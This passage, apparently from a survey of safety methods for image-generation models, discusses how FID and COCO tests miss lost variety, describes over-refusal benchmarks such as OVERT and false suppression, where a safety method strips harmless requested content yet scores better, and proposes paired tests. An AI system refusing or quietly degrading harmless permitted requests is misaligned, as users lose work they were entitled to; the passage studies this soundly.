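The face experiment described earlier comes closer to measuring the distribution that should remain, because Kim and colleagues compared the generated faces with real photographs of men, the permitted images in this test. Safe Denoiser lowered FID from 109.07 to 96.57, while Shielded Diffusion raised it to 130.52. Shielded Diffusion produced slightly fewer female faces (53.1% compared with 55.6%), but many of its images contained visible artefacts. Part of Safe Denoiser's gain comes from a larger share of male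 faces, so we cannot tell from FID whether the male faces kept their original variety.

The COCO test measures variety within a prompt poorly because it uses only one image per caption. If a service generated one image for each caption with the original model, stored it, and returned it to every user, its expected FID on COCO would be the same as the original model's, even though there would be no variety within a prompt. Losing this variety affects FID only if it also changes the set of images as a whole, for example by making the images for every caption more typical.

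### Harmless requests that look risky

COCO captions mostly describe street scenes, food, animals and sports, so they rarely test the border between safe and unsafe content. A method could do well on them and still alter images of swimwear, medical illustrations or paintings of battles. *OVERT* (2025) is a benchmark for this problem. It measures over-refusal, where a system declines a harmless request, and contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe prompts in nine categories.

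Steering methods almost never refuse, but they may return an image that lacks something the user legitimately asked for. Counting refusals would miss this. A judge would have to check whether each image still contains what the user requested and compare the result with images from the unprotected model. False alarms are easier to count for guards that stop a run, as in the tests of latent guards described earlier.

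False suppression can even lower the attack success rate, making a defense look better. One of the UnlearnDiff prompts shown in *Decoupled Safety Control* asks for a "painting of female body" by the seventeenth-century artist Artemisia Gentileschi. Whether a nude in that style is unsafe depends on the service's rules, but the benchmark would count even an image of an empty room as a successful defense.

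### Measurements that are missing

The most useful addition would be a large paired test of current models on harmless prompts. Researchers could take several thousand prompts, including many with people and some from *OVERT*, and generate 20 images per prompt with and without the safety method, using the same noise at the start and at each step. Most of the COCO results above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the newest model among them is Stable Diffusion 3, so the test should include FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image.

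Such a test could report the share of images that changed visibly and compare it with the share that were unsafe before guidance. For an exact method, the two shares would be close. An object detector could count people, faces and requested objects before and after guidance, which would show whether a method avoids nudity by removing people. With 20 images per prompt, the test could also compare variety within each prompt.

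Pairing also helps evaluate safety, because an average can improve while some images get worse. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) found that classifier-free guidance lowered the average reciprocal of the requested class's probability, which depends mainly on the samples where that probability is lowest. It did not raise the probability for every sample. A safety method could similarly turn some safe images into unsafe ones while reducing the total number of unsafe images, and attack success rates alone would not show this.

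For prompts that produce both safe and unsafe images, the guided images should be compared with images from rejection sampling. Researchers could compute FID, or the less biased Kernel Inception Distance, between the two sets. They could also compute it between two halves of the rejection-sampled set to measure how much distance arises by chance.
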